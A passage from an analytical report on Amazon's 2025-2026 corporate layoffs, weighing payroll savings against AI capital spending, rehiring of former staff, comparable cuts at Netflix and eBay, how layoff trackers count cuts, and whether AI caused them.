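| Planned capital spending in 2026 ($220 billion) | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Operating income, year to September 2026 (about $104 billion) | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Annualised rise in depreciation and amortisation ($19.2 billion) | 1.3% | 39% |

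The last row uses the second quarter of 2026, when depreciation and amortisation were $4.8 billion higher than a year earlier. The 30,000 job cuts could have offset about two-fifths of that increase.

Job cuts may also have helped Amazon reach its highest operating margin ever. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon made $28.1 billion of operating income on $201.9 billion of sales, a margin of 13.9%. Savings of about $1.9 billion in the quarter would account for 0.9 percentage points of that margin. The contribution would be 0.7 points if each job cut saved $190,000, and about 1.5 points if each saved $400,000.

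Amazon's operating income was $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but it would have been $21.7 billion without the severance charge and a $2.5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator (Amazon, 2025). That adjusted figure gives a margin of 12.0%, so the margin improved by 1.9 points over the year. Savings from job cuts could explain almost half of that improvement if Amazon replaced nobody and each job cost $250,000.

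That figure is an estimated upper limit, assuming each job cost $250,000. AWS's operating income rose by $6.4 billion over the same year, more than three times the quarter's estimated payroll saving. Because AWS has a much higher margin than Amazon's retail business, its growing share of sales would have raised the company's overall margin even without layoffs.

The savings could matter even more for Amazon's market value. At the closing price on 29 October, the company was worth about $2.7 trillion, or roughly 26 times its operating income over the previous year. If investors valued the payroll savings at the same multiple, $7.5 billion a year would add about $190 billion to that value. They might well value the savings less, because job cuts cannot keep raising income for as long as business growth can.

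Depreciation will soon exceed any savings from job cuts. If $120 billion of this year's spending goes on servers with a five-year life, those servers will add $24 billion a year to depreciation. To offset that, Amazon would have to cut 96,000 jobs, about a third of its remaining corporate staff, each costing $250,000 a year. It plans to buy even more servers in 2027. Job cuts can soften the effect on profit for a year or two, but in the longer run the new data centres have to earn enough to cover their own depreciation.

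The argument does not explain the October 2026 cuts in Stores. Cutting 1,000 jobs would save about $63 million a quarter, or 0.03% of sales, which is too little for investors to notice. Amazon must have had another reason for that round, unless it was part of a much larger plan to reduce costs.

A saving worth 7% of operating income is large enough to make it hard to fully accept Jassy's claim that the first round of cuts was "not really financially driven," though none of this shows what Amazon's executives intended.

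### Investors' reaction on 29 October

Amazon's shares closed 4.3% lower at $243.79 on the day it published its third-quarter results, then fell by more than 7% in after-hours trading, according to the South Korean news site inews24 (정, 2026, *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락*). D'Innocenzio also reported a 7% after-hours fall. Herrera reported 5%, which was the initial reaction.

Amazon published its results after the market closed, so only the second fall in its shares was a response to them. The first came on a bad day for technology shares. Alphabet had reported weaker growth and higher cash use the evening before, and its shares fell sharply that Thursday.

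Investors had several reasons to be disappointed with Amazon, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was about cash:

| | Amazon's figure | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $201.9 billion | $202.2 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.89 | $1.97 |
| Advertising sales | $19.6 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Operating income forecast for the fourth quarter | $28.5–33.5 billion | Higher |

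Investors may have worried more about the shortfall in advertising than the small one in total sales, because advertising helps pay for the capital spending. D'Innocenzio reported that investors were concerned about how quickly Amazon was using up cash, and Herrera described a wider fear that any slowdown could mean the end of an AI bubble.

Jassy said on the earnings call that Amazon could afford the plan. He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said the investment would permanently increase the company's revenue and free cash flow, according to 华尔街见闻. Amazon's access to the bond market supports his claim that it can afford the plan, but a permanent increase in revenue and free cash flow depends on whether customers keep paying for the new capacity.

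Analysts who commented publicly on Amazon's cash focused mostly on capital spending and debt, and none seems to have argued that payroll savings would make the plan affordable. Herrera contrasted the job cuts in Stores and devices with Amazon's seasonal warehouse hiring, but did not describe them as a source of money.

The fall did not last. On 1 December, the day Amazon priced the convertible bond, its shares closed at $262.48, almost 8% above their 29 October close. Amazon announced no cut to its spending plan between those dates.

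## Approaches to former employees

In August 2026, about two months before the cuts in Stores, AWS recruiters emailed former Amazon employees about coming back. Business Insider saw some of the emails and reported on them in September. Rehired former employees are often called "boomerang" hires, and one recruiter described the campaign as "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative". Swami Sivasubramanian is the AWS vice president who oversees its AI agent organisation.

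### What the recruiters offered

Sivasubramanian's organisation had job openings in AI and machine learning, according to Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's report. One former employee received an email with the line "a lot has changed since you were here". A recruiter for AWS Finance offered someone a faster interview process.

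Amazon had laid off some of the people it approached. Business Standard does not specify whether Sivasubramanian's organisation or another team contacted those people, so his campaign may have targeted mostly people who had resigned. It is also unclear how many people were contacted.

Anyone who got one of the August emails as a laid-off former employee had probably lost their job in May or earlier, most likely in one of the two large rounds. The people who lost their jobs in Stores in October still worked at Amazon in August. Those cut from the AGI team on 22 July probably did too, because the usual 90 days of paid notice would have kept them on the payroll until about 20 October.

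The known recruiting emails came from AWS, while the October cuts were mainly in Stores. Free Press Journal covered both in one article, which could give the impression that Amazon was inviting back the same people it was dismissing.

### Amazon's reply

Haley Silva, an Amazon spokesperson, told Business Insider that rehiring was a longstanding practice across the company. She said Amazon could consider former employees, including those it had laid off, for open jobs, depending on its hiring needs. She also said the outreach was not specifically aimed at people who had left over the five-day office rule. Amazon has not changed that rule, so anyone who left because of it would have to accept it on returning.

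Amazon also denied that this was a new hiring strategy for AI, according to *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help* (Ramesh, 2026). Silva said Amazon's rehiring and interview practices were the same throughout the company.

There is good evidence that the practice is old. AWS (2022) reported that it was on pace to more than double its hires of former employees that year. Adam Selipsky, its chief executive at the time, had himself left in 2016 and returned in 2021. Amazon also has a web page that promises to rehire former warehouse workers "faster than before".

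The AWS article is weaker evidence about laid-off staff. It came out in October 2022, a month before the first large corporate layoffs, and the returning employees whose reasons for leaving it describes had left by choice. It also lists remote work as one reason people came back, but the office rule has since largely ended that option.

Amazon has rehired at least one person it laid off. People Matters' *Amazon's layoff* reported that Paige Cipriani lost her job in January 2023 and returned to the same social marketing team four months later, in a newly opened position on a different line of business.

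Amazon's reply does not rule out a special effort to recruit AI staff. A company can have a general policy of considering former employees while one short-staffed organisation actively seeks them out. The recruiter's use of the word "initiative" suggests that Sivasubramanian's organisation was actively seeking them.

### Amazon's technology hiring in 2026

Amazon has kept hiring engineers during the layoffs, including most of the 11,000 or so interns and junior employees due to join in 2026. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said Amazon was hiring "just as many software developers as we ever had", according to CRN's *AWS CEO Says AI Not ‘Taking Away Jobs’*.

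Fore reported in *‘Wipe out and change are different’* (2026) that Amazon employed more software developers by June 2026 than it had two years earlier. Yet software engineers were the largest group in the Washington layoffs. If that report is right, Amazon hired more developers than it lost over those two years, although much of the growth may have come before the cuts began in October 2025.

Garman's reasons for hiring juniors are almost the opposite of the usual reasons for rehiring former employees. He told Platformer that entry-level staff are "your cheapest employees", have no bad habits and can learn the company's culture. He also argued that a company that keeps the same people for 15 years misses out on new ideas. Returning employees cost more and already have Amazon's habits, good and bad, but they need less training. A fast-growing business could reasonably want both juniors and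 returning employees.

These hiring figures do not show how many AI specialists Amazon wants or how many former employees it has rehired. A count of open jobs would help only a little, because companies sometimes advertise one job in several cities or fill several jobs from one advertisement.

### Why a company may cut and rehire at once

The simplest explanation is that Amazon needs different skills, which probably accounts for some of the AWS outreach. Amazon could have too many recruiters and too few people who know how to train AI models, and retraining the recruiters would take years. But Amazon also cut jobs in its AI model teams in January and July 2026, and laid off scientists in October 2025. Garman told Platformer that Amazon increasingly looks for the ability to learn rather than existing skills. By that standard, many of the engineers it laid off could have learned the new work.

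Separate budgets can have the same effect. A vice president in Stores who has to reduce costs cannot normally keep an engineer on the payroll just because AWS has a vacancy. AWS was growing much faster than Stores, so it had more reason to hire. Amazon tries to move people between divisions during their 90-day paid notice period, but this works only if a suitable job opens in that time. Someone who learned in January that their job was being cut would have left before AWS began its August campaign.

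Former employees also cost less to find and train. As an illustration, if an engineer costs $250,000 a year and does half the normal amount of work while settling in, Amazon loses $62,500 of work on a newcomer who needs six months and about $21,000 on a returner who needs two. Amazon also laid off recruiters, including one described by CRN who had spent four years at the company and specialised in mid-level and senior engineers. A list of former colleagues is useful to the smaller recruiting team.

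An employer might also rehire people on worse terms. Leaders' *When workers crawl back to their jobs* summarised a Seattle Times report that laid-off employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Google were returning to their old jobs on temporary contracts with lower pay and no benefits. Outside recruiters sometimes approached them without knowing they had just lost the same job. Nothing in the accounts of the August emails suggests that AWS was offering such contracts.

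Finally, the cut may have been a mistake. An executive can underestimate how much work a team does, or find out too late that only one person understood an important system. If notice and severance come to 23 weeks' pay, as they would for someone with five years of service under the 2022 formula, Amazon saves no wages if it rehires that person within 23 weeks of announcing the cut. For the January 2026 round, the 23 weeks ended in early July, so Amazon would have saved some wages even on people it rehired after the August emails.

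Most of the evidence that could separate these explanations is in Amazon's personnel records:

| Explanation | What would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Different skills | Returners do work that the layoffs largely spared | AWS wanted AI staff, but Amazon had also cut AI teams |
| Separate budgets | Growing divisions rehire people whom shrinking ones cut | The known emails came from AWS, but reports do not give the recipients' old divisions |
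| Cheaper search and training | Former employees fill vacancies faster and become productive sooner | AWS Finance offered one person a faster interview |
| Lower pay | Returners do similar work for less | Laid-off staff have returned on contracts, according to the Seattle Times |
| Mistaken cut | Amazon soon reopens the same jobs, or managers admit an error | Cipriani returned to her old team, but to a new position |

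The most useful figure would be the share of eliminated jobs that Amazon refilled within a year, whether with the same person or someone else. A high share in the same teams would suggest that Amazon had cut too many jobs. Rehiring people for new work in other teams would fit the explanations based on skills or budgets.

The most likely reason for Sivasubramanian's campaign, on the available evidence, is that a growing division needed AI skills. The AWS Finance offer fits Amazon's claim of a wider practice better than the campaign does, because it came from a finance team, but it is a single email.

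### How common boomerang hires are

A few figures give an idea of what is normal, though they measure different things:

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier, a seller of workforce software | Laid-off employees whom the same employer later rehired | About 5.3% |
| Harvard Business Review | New hires who had quit the same employer and returned within 36 months | Up to 28% |
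| CNBC, on Google | Software engineers hired for AI work in 2025 who had worked there before | About 20% |

Visier analysed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies around the world, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). If Amazon rehired at the rate Visier found, about 1,600 of the 30,000 people cut in its two large rounds, or roughly 5%, would eventually return. Rehiring hundreds of them would therefore not be unusual.

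Axios' headline is stronger than Visier's figure supports. A 5.3% return rate means almost 95% of laid-off employees do not return, and it covers all laid-off employees, not only those who lost their jobs to AI. But the figure leaves out jobs that an employer cuts and later gives to someone new, so it is a poor measure of how many layoffs employers reverse.

The 28% and 20% figures are higher partly because they are shares of new hires. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people and later hires 250, including 50 of those it laid off. Those 50 are 5% of its laid-off staff but 20% of its hires. Ramesh, who relayed the Google figure, did not say how many of those engineers Google had laid off. Still, the figure suggests that contacting former AI staff is a common way to recruit in a field where experienced people are scarce.

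### Whether returners do better than new hires

Research gives mixed support for rehiring. In *In with the Old?* (2021), JR Keller, Rebecca Kehoe and colleagues compared about 2,000 rehired former employees with more than 10,000 other external hires at a large healthcare organisation. The rehires performed better on average, especially in jobs that required a lot of coordination with colleagues. That could apply to AWS, where engineers often have to work with many other teams, but a healthcare organisation is a very different employer.

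*Welcome Back?* (2021), by John Arnold and colleagues, studied managers at a large retailer and found that rehired managers performed about as well as they had before leaving, while other recruits improved more over time. The rehired managers were also more likely to leave again. An employer that needs help quickly may still prefer former employees, but it benefits less from their quick start if they soon resign.

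Neither result provides much evidence about people who return after a mass layoff. They may know the company well but trust it less than someone who resigned on good terms.

### Employers who regretted cuts

The best-known figures on employers' regret over job cuts come from companies with something to sell. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when employers hire, found that three in ten US hiring managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI later had to rehire for the same or similar roles. Ramesh's account of the survey gives no sample size. The figure counts managers, not jobs, so a manager who cut 20 positions and refilled one could count the same as one who refilled all 20. The managers who rehired also did not necessarily bring back the same people.

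Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision-makers in early 2025. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of this group, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, admitted to wrong decisions about those redundancies. A "wrong decision" could mean cutting too many jobs, choosing the wrong people or handling the process badly.

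Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a much clearer case of a mistaken cut. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that it said had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, let the affected staff keep their jobs, and acknowledged that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors.

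Other reversals are harder to interpret. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff is hiring again* (Royle, 2023) reports that Salesforce, a business software company, laid off about 10% of its staff in early 2023 and by September was encouraging former employees to return. The company may have cut too many people, or its needs may have changed.

Maria Colacurcio, who runs the pay-analysis company Syndio, describes one case in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (2026). Syndio laid off a labour economist who had worked there for five years during a company redesign in May 2026, and had rehired him by late August. Chief executives rarely publicise such reversals, which is one reason to expect regretted cuts to be more common than the public examples suggest.

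## Job cuts at Netflix and eBay, and how layoffs are counted

Netflix and eBay each announced cuts of about 1,000 jobs in October 2026, within two weeks of Amazon confirming that it had cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in Stores. Both companies are far smaller than Amazon, so they cut a much larger share of their staff.

### Netflix

Netflix's co-chief executives, Greg Peters and Ted Sarandos, announced job cuts in an email to employees on 14 October. They planned to lay off about 6% of the workforce, mostly in the product, technology, legal and human resources teams, according to *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Netflix had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so 6% is roughly 960 people.

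The two executives wrote that Netflix had to be "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources". *Netflix to lay off around 1,000 employees, or 6% of the workforce* (Sunil, 2026) quotes them calling the business "strong and growing" and promising to keep investing "aggressively in high impact areas". AI does not appear in the passages the press quoted, and Netflix declined to add anything to the email. A "high impact area" could be an AI project, but could equally be advertising, live programming or games, all of which Netflix has been expanding.

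Netflix earned $3.4 billion in the second quarter, up 9% from a year earlier, on revenue of $12.56 billion, up 13%. Its last big round of layoffs came in 2022, when it was losing subscribers. In 2026 the pressure came more from competition. Sunil reported that the time people spend watching Netflix has stagnated and that YouTube is taking a growing share of viewing and advertising. Netflix's forecast for the third quarter had also fallen short of Wall Street's expectations.

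### eBay

eBay disclosed its plan in a regulatory filing on 20 October. It would cut about 9% of its global workforce at a cost of $130 million to $150 million, mainly for severance and other benefits, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). The filing gave no number of jobs. Reuters estimated about 1,100, while Betz (2026), in *eBay to cut about 1,000 jobs in second round of layoffs*, put it at about 1,000.

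By those estimates, eBay's plan costs between $118,000 and $150,000 per job cut. Amazon's severance charges for its two large rounds came to about $84,000 per job. eBay's figure covers more than severance, so the difference does not show that eBay was more generous.

eBay said the savings would support "strategic and operating initiatives", as EconoTimes paraphrased the filing. Betz gave the aim as streamlining operations and focusing on the main areas of growth. Neither reason refers to AI. As with Amazon and Netflix, the wording is too general to show why eBay needed fewer people. Shortage of revenue is an unlikely reason, since second-quarter revenue rose 15% in a year, according to Tech Times UK's *eBay Axes 1,000 Jobs in 9% Staff Cull Despite Surging Stock* (2026).

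This was eBay's second major round of the year (Morton, 2026, *eBay Cuts 9% Of Workforce In Second Major Round Of Layoffs*). In February the company announced a plan to cut about 800 jobs. The two rounds total between 1,800 and 1,900 jobs. If hiring and resignations roughly balanced, that is about 15% of the staff eBay had at the start of the year. Most of the October cuts will take effect in the first quarter of 2027.

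### The three companies compared

| | Amazon (Stores) | Netflix | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in October 2026 | 7 October | 14 October | 20 October |
| Jobs | Fewer than 1,000 | About 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,100 |
| Share of workforce | At most 0.4% of corporate employees | About 6% | About 9% |
| Teams | Customer service, selling partner services, retail engineering | Product, technology, legal, human resources | Global workforce |
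| Stated reason | A structure better suited to its priorities | Discipline about people and resources, to invest in high-impact areas | Simpler operations and a focus on growth |
| Revenue growth, second quarter | 20% | 13% | 15% |
| Capital spending | About $220 billion planned for 2026 | Under $1 billion in 2024 | Under $1 billion in 2024 |

The percentage for Amazon excludes warehouse staff because Netflix and eBay employ mostly office workers. If Amazon had cut its corporate workforce as deeply as Netflix did, it would have lost between 16,000 and 19,000 people in October. Amazon's two large rounds, which removed between 8.6% and 10% of its corporate employees, are more comparable to eBay's 9% cut.

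The capital spending figures for Netflix and eBay come from their annual reports for 2024, when Amazon spent $77.7 billion. Neither company is building data centres on anything like Amazon's scale, yet both cut a substantial part of their staff while revenue was growing. Companies can therefore make layoffs of this kind without spending heavily on data centres, which weakens the argument that Amazon's cuts must be connected to its $220 billion spending plan because the two happened in the same year.

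The comparison does not rule out a connection between Amazon's job cuts and its capital spending, since companies can make similar cuts for different reasons. Netflix also invests heavily, but in films and series, on which it planned to spend about $18 billion in 2025. Its accounts do not treat this as capital expenditure. Wanting to spend more on programmes gives executives the same reason to save on salaries as wanting to spend more on servers.

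A company with low capital spending may still spend a lot on AI, because AI spending can also appear elsewhere in its accounts. Netflix, for example, rents much of its computing from AWS and would record a higher bill for AI services as an operating expense.

The three companies are a poor sample because the press covered them together for cutting jobs. A proper test of a link between spending and job cuts would also include companies that spend heavily but cut no jobs, and companies that neither spend heavily nor cut jobs.

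### How the totals are made

News reports often place rounds like these inside a larger total for the month or the year. The totals differ widely because their compilers count different things:

| Source | Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 692,510 job cuts, including 178,450 in technology | January to November 2026 | Plans announced by US-based employers in all industries |
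| TrueUp | 196,349 people | 1 January to 23 October 2026 | Reported layoffs at technology companies, including planned ones |
| Crunchbase | At least 94,046 people | January to August 2026 | Technology workers in its US tracker |
| NDTV Profit | More than 5,000 jobs | October 2026 | Technology companies' plans, press estimates and tracker entries |
| WARNTracker | More than 4,000 people | December 2026 | Jobs due to end that month, from legal notices |

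Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an American firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, usually at their former employer's expense. Its monthly report is the most widely quoted count of layoffs in the United States. CME Group (2026) advises reading the report with caution, partly because it does not separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later.

Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to that month's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Consumer products companies announced 16,807 job cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. The company's plan probably accounts for most of both increases, which would mean that Challenger counted several years of job losses in a single month.

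Reports on the figures do not always make that distinction. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a summary of a story in The Hill, says employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, when they had only announced the cuts. Horsley and Martin (2026), in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*, reported that new applications for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades. People apply for benefits only after losing their pay, so a plan announced in November may not affect applications for months or years.

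Challenger's count also covers only a small part of all job losses, because most layoffs are too small or too ordinary for employers to announce. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month of 2025, about 20 times the number of cuts announced in November 2026.

TechRepublic's headline figure of 196,000 comes from TrueUp. According to *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026), it includes cuts that companies have announced but not completed, as well as workers in non-technical jobs. A recruiter or lawyer laid off by Netflix is therefore counted as a technology layoff. Crunchbase's total is much lower, partly because it stops in August and probably also because it leaves out many workers outside the United States. TrueUp's monthly average is still about 70% higher than Crunchbase's.

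NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, reached its October total of 5,000 job cuts by adding up company disclosures, press estimates and entries from trackers. EconoTimes lists six of the month's rounds: those at Netflix and eBay, Amazon's separate cuts in Stores and devices, nearly 660 jobs at the software company HubSpot, and about 200 at the mapping and navigation software company TomTom. Together they come to at most about 4,200 jobs. If NDTV Profit counted all six, at least 800 of its total must have come from other companies.

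The total of 4,200 uses upper limits for Amazon. Replacing "fewer than 1,000" with the rough estimate of 630 from the Washington notice would lower the total by almost 400. HubSpot, like eBay, expects to complete most of its cuts in early 2027, so "October layoffs" here means layoffs first reported in October.

WARNTracker gets its layoff data from the WARN notices that employers file. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) used this data to find more than 4,000 people due to lose their jobs that month, 2,346 of them at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream. The notices give exact dates and places, which announcements often lack, but they don't cover layoffs below the legal thresholds.

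### Where double counting enters

One round of layoffs can produce several news stories, which can lead to double counting. Reuters' early report of 30,000 Amazon cuts, the two announcements that followed and the 4,501 jobs in the Washington notices would add up to about 64,500 job cuts if counted separately, instead of 30,000. No tracker is known to have made that mistake with Amazon, but avoiding it means working out which reports describe the same jobs. That is harder for smaller rounds, such as the Stores cuts, whose Washington notice came late.

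Mixing dates causes another kind of double counting. A tracker that uses announcement dates counts all of Amazon's October 2025 round in 2025, while one that uses leaving dates counts the employees who left in 2026 under that year. Both can be right, but anyone who adds the first tracker's 2025 total to the second's 2026 total will count those employees twice. Adding two trackers' totals for the same year double-counts more people, since both will include most of the large rounds.

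Trackers can also miss job cuts. When a company gives no number, as Amazon did not for two of its 2026 rounds, a tracker has to guess, enter zero or leave the round out. The errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

### How a cut comes to be labelled as due to AI

Challenger classifies job cuts by the reason the employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that this is not an independent measure of what caused them. The AI count leaves out cuts where an employer replaces staff with software but calls it a reorganisation, and includes cuts where an employer cites AI to impress investors.

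Roger Lee, who founded Layoffs.fyi in 2020 to track tech layoffs, uses a broader test. He counts a layoff as AI-related if either the company or the press has linked it to AI. By that test, 33% of the layoffs he tracked in 2026 were AI-related, compared with 1% in 2024. Lee told Crunchbase News that even the largest of these layoffs did not prove that AI had taken over the work of the people dismissed.

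His 33% is a share of layoff events, not jobs, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose a tracker lists 100 layoffs. In 33 of them, a start-up cites AI and dismisses 20 people, and in each of the other 67, a larger company gives a different reason and dismisses 500. Layoffs citing AI then make up 33% of the events but only 2% of the jobs. If the 33 layoffs citing AI were instead the larger ones, their share of the jobs would be far above 33%.

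HubSpot's layoffs are hard to classify under either method because its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, described a change of strategy that involved AI but said that efficiency gains from AI had not driven the cuts. A journalist could reasonably link the layoffs to AI, though the company would have grounds to object.

Amazon's October 2025 round is just as hard to classify, because Beth Galetti and Andy Jassy gave different accounts of AI's role in it. The choice between their accounts matters for the national figures, because the 14,000 jobs would make up about a quarter of the 54,836 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in 2025.

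### Challenger's latest figures

US-based employers attributed 20,992 of the cuts they announced in November 2026 to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger report. That was more than 16 times the number in October, which must therefore have been below 1,312:

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
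| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | Fewer than 1,312 | Under 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

If Challenger counted the Netflix and eBay cuts in full in October, it cannot have attributed both to AI, because its October figure for AI-attributed cuts is too low to include both rounds.

A few large announcements can change the count substantially. May and November together accounted for 42% of the year's AI total, while August, September and October accounted for 6%. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. 中财网 reported that Procter & Gamble intends to achieve its reduction through automation. That one plan may therefore also make up most of November's AI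 count. Such a monthly jump is weak evidence that AI suddenly began to replace more people.

The rise in AI's share over the whole year is harder to dismiss. It was partly due to a 41% fall in total cuts, including a 92% fall in government cuts from an exceptionally high level in 2025. But with government cuts excluded from both years, AI's share still rose from about 6% to 21%. The number of cuts attributed to AI also grew by 160%. Employers are clearly naming AI as a reason for cuts much more often, whether or not they are using it to replace more people.

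Market and economic conditions were still the most common reason for job cuts in November 2026, accounting for one-third of the total, or about 25,000. In May, AI was well ahead of market and economic conditions, which accounted for 16,587 cuts, followed by the closure of shops, offices or departments, with 14,546. In November 2025, restructuring led with 20,217 cuts, ahead of closures with 17,140, while AI accounted for 6,280, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

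These categories overlap. A company that merges two departments because software now does part of their work could truthfully attribute the job cuts to restructuring, a closure or AI. Some of the growth in the AI count may therefore come from employers citing AI for cuts they would have called restructuring in 2025.

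## Whether AI caused the cuts

Amazon's executives, its critics and outside economists have offered five main explanations for its job cuts. Each makes different predictions about which jobs Amazon would cut, when it would cut them and whether it would fill them again:

| Explanation | Jobs Amazon would cut | Timing | Refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work of the people who left | Jobs whose main tasks an AI tool now handles | Soon after each team starts using the tool | None, even if the workload grows |
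| Amazon expects AI to do the work soon and cuts in advance | Jobs that executives think AI will be able to do | Before the tools have proved themselves | Some, if the forecast was too optimistic |
| Spending on AI leaves less money for salaries | Well-paid jobs outside the units that build and sell AI | When spending rises or cash runs short | Little, except with cheaper staff |
| Amazon is undoing its pandemic hiring | Jobs in the teams that grew fastest in 2020 and 2021 | Soon after demand returned to normal, with smaller cuts later | None |
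| Amazon wants fewer layers of management | Managers, especially those with few direct reports | During reorganisations | None for managers, but other staff stay |

Several of these can be true at once, and different rounds can have different causes.

### AI already does the work

Amazon's choice of teams in October 2026 gives this explanation some support. Amazon has AI tools that handle requests from shoppers and merchants, and it cut jobs in customer service and selling partner services. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs list customer service among the fields where AI is holding back employment. But the office workers who left Stores probably did not answer shoppers' and merchants' requests themselves.

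AI is a weaker explanation for the two large rounds. Amazon cut recruiters, scientists and executive assistants as well as engineers, and it has not described any tool that took over all that work. Its main coding tool, Kiro, was three months old when Amazon announced the first round, and the severance charges suggest that Amazon had planned both rounds by then. Older AI tools were upgrading Amazon's Java programs in 2024, so AI may have removed some work, but probably not the work of 30,000 people.

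Amazon has also kept hiring developers and junior employees, which is evidence against this explanation. But it might have hired even more without AI, so the hiring does not rule out an effect.

Some evidence suggests that AI adds work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who do not. But busy people may be more likely to use AI, so the finding is weak evidence on whether AI saves time.

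### Amazon expects AI to do the work

The timing fits this explanation well. Four months before the first large round of cuts, Andy Jassy forecast that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, and Beth Galetti cited AI when she announced that round. A company acting on a forecast can cut jobs before its AI tools are ready, so slow adoption doesn't count against this explanation.

The jobs Amazon cut partly fit the explanation that AI caused the cuts. Jassy had named coding among the tasks that AI agents were taking on, and software engineers were the largest group on the Washington lists. But Amazon's plan to recruit thousands of junior staff does not fit that explanation.

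Other companies appear to act on such forecasts. In Harvard Business Review, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan described a December 2025 survey of about 1,000 executives. About 60% had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put in place. That gap is too wide to dismiss, even though the survey relied on executives' own accounts of their motives.

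Jassy denied that AI was behind the first round, which counts against this explanation, though he may have meant only that AI was not yet doing the work. Amazon's timing would also be unusual, because it made its largest cuts while its sales were growing strongly. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

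Companies can also act on an AI forecast without laying anyone off. In his April 2025 letter to shareholders, Jassy described one group of AI benefits as "cost avoidance and productivity", according to Fortune (2025). Avoiding a cost can mean leaving a vacancy open. The best evidence that Amazon cut jobs in anticipation of AI savings would be an internal plan that based a team's headcount on those savings, but no such plan is public.

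### AI spending leaves less money for salaries

Amazon's own words give this explanation some support. In her October 2025 memo, Galetti wrote that Amazon was "shifting resources to ensure we're investing in our biggest bets", as quoted by DW. AI is clearly one of those bets. Microsoft has named rising AI investment as one reason for its job cuts, Grace L. reported, whereas Amazon has rejected that explanation for its layoffs.

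Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced layoffs, argued in April 2026 that companies are moving money from some jobs to AI, whether or not AI is taking over the work. That could be true of Amazon's large rounds of cuts. The savings would pay for only a few per cent of the $220 billion, but they could noticeably protect the company's profit margin.

The timing is weaker evidence that a cash shortage caused the cuts. Amazon made its largest cuts when its businesses still brought in slightly more cash than it spent on equipment. By autumn 2026 it had a large shortfall, yet it cut far fewer jobs. A shortage could still explain the largest cuts if executives acted early because they knew how much they were about to spend.

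Amazon also cut jobs in its AI model teams in January and July 2026. A company moving money from salaries to AI would probably protect those teams, though Amazon could still have been moving money from researchers to chips. Its hiring of junior staff is consistent with an effort to lower the average cost per employee.

Companies are putting money into data centres across the United States. Lichtenberg reported that Goldman's economists estimate construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the general construction trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 published in June 2026. These jobs end when the buildings are finished. The estimate is evidence of how much companies are building, but it does not show that the money came from office salaries.

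### Amazon is undoing pandemic hiring

Jeff Bezos linked Amazon's earlier layoffs partly to its rapid growth during the pandemic, according to a paraphrase in Free Press Journal. He was speaking to the Fox News presenter Bret Baier on the day Amazon confirmed the October 2026 cuts. Judging by *Jeff Bezos reveals his vision for America's next frontier* (Price, 2026), the interview was mostly about space travel and AI.

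Fortune (2025) gave a similar explanation for the first large round, suggesting that Amazon was still trying to get the size of its workforce right. The cuts in recruiting fit this account, because a company whose growth has slowed needs fewer recruiters.

The delay is the main problem with explaining the later cuts as a correction of pandemic overhiring. Online shopping returned to more normal growth in 2022, and Amazon cut 27,000 corporate jobs that winter and the following spring. Those cuts should have left less overhiring to correct, but the next wave was slightly larger and began more than two years after the first ended.

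Resignations should also have reduced the surplus. If 10% of the people Amazon hired in 2021 left each year, about a third would have gone by October 2025 without any layoffs. Amazon would still have had a surplus only if it had replaced many of them, and that would have been a later decision, not a result of the pandemic.

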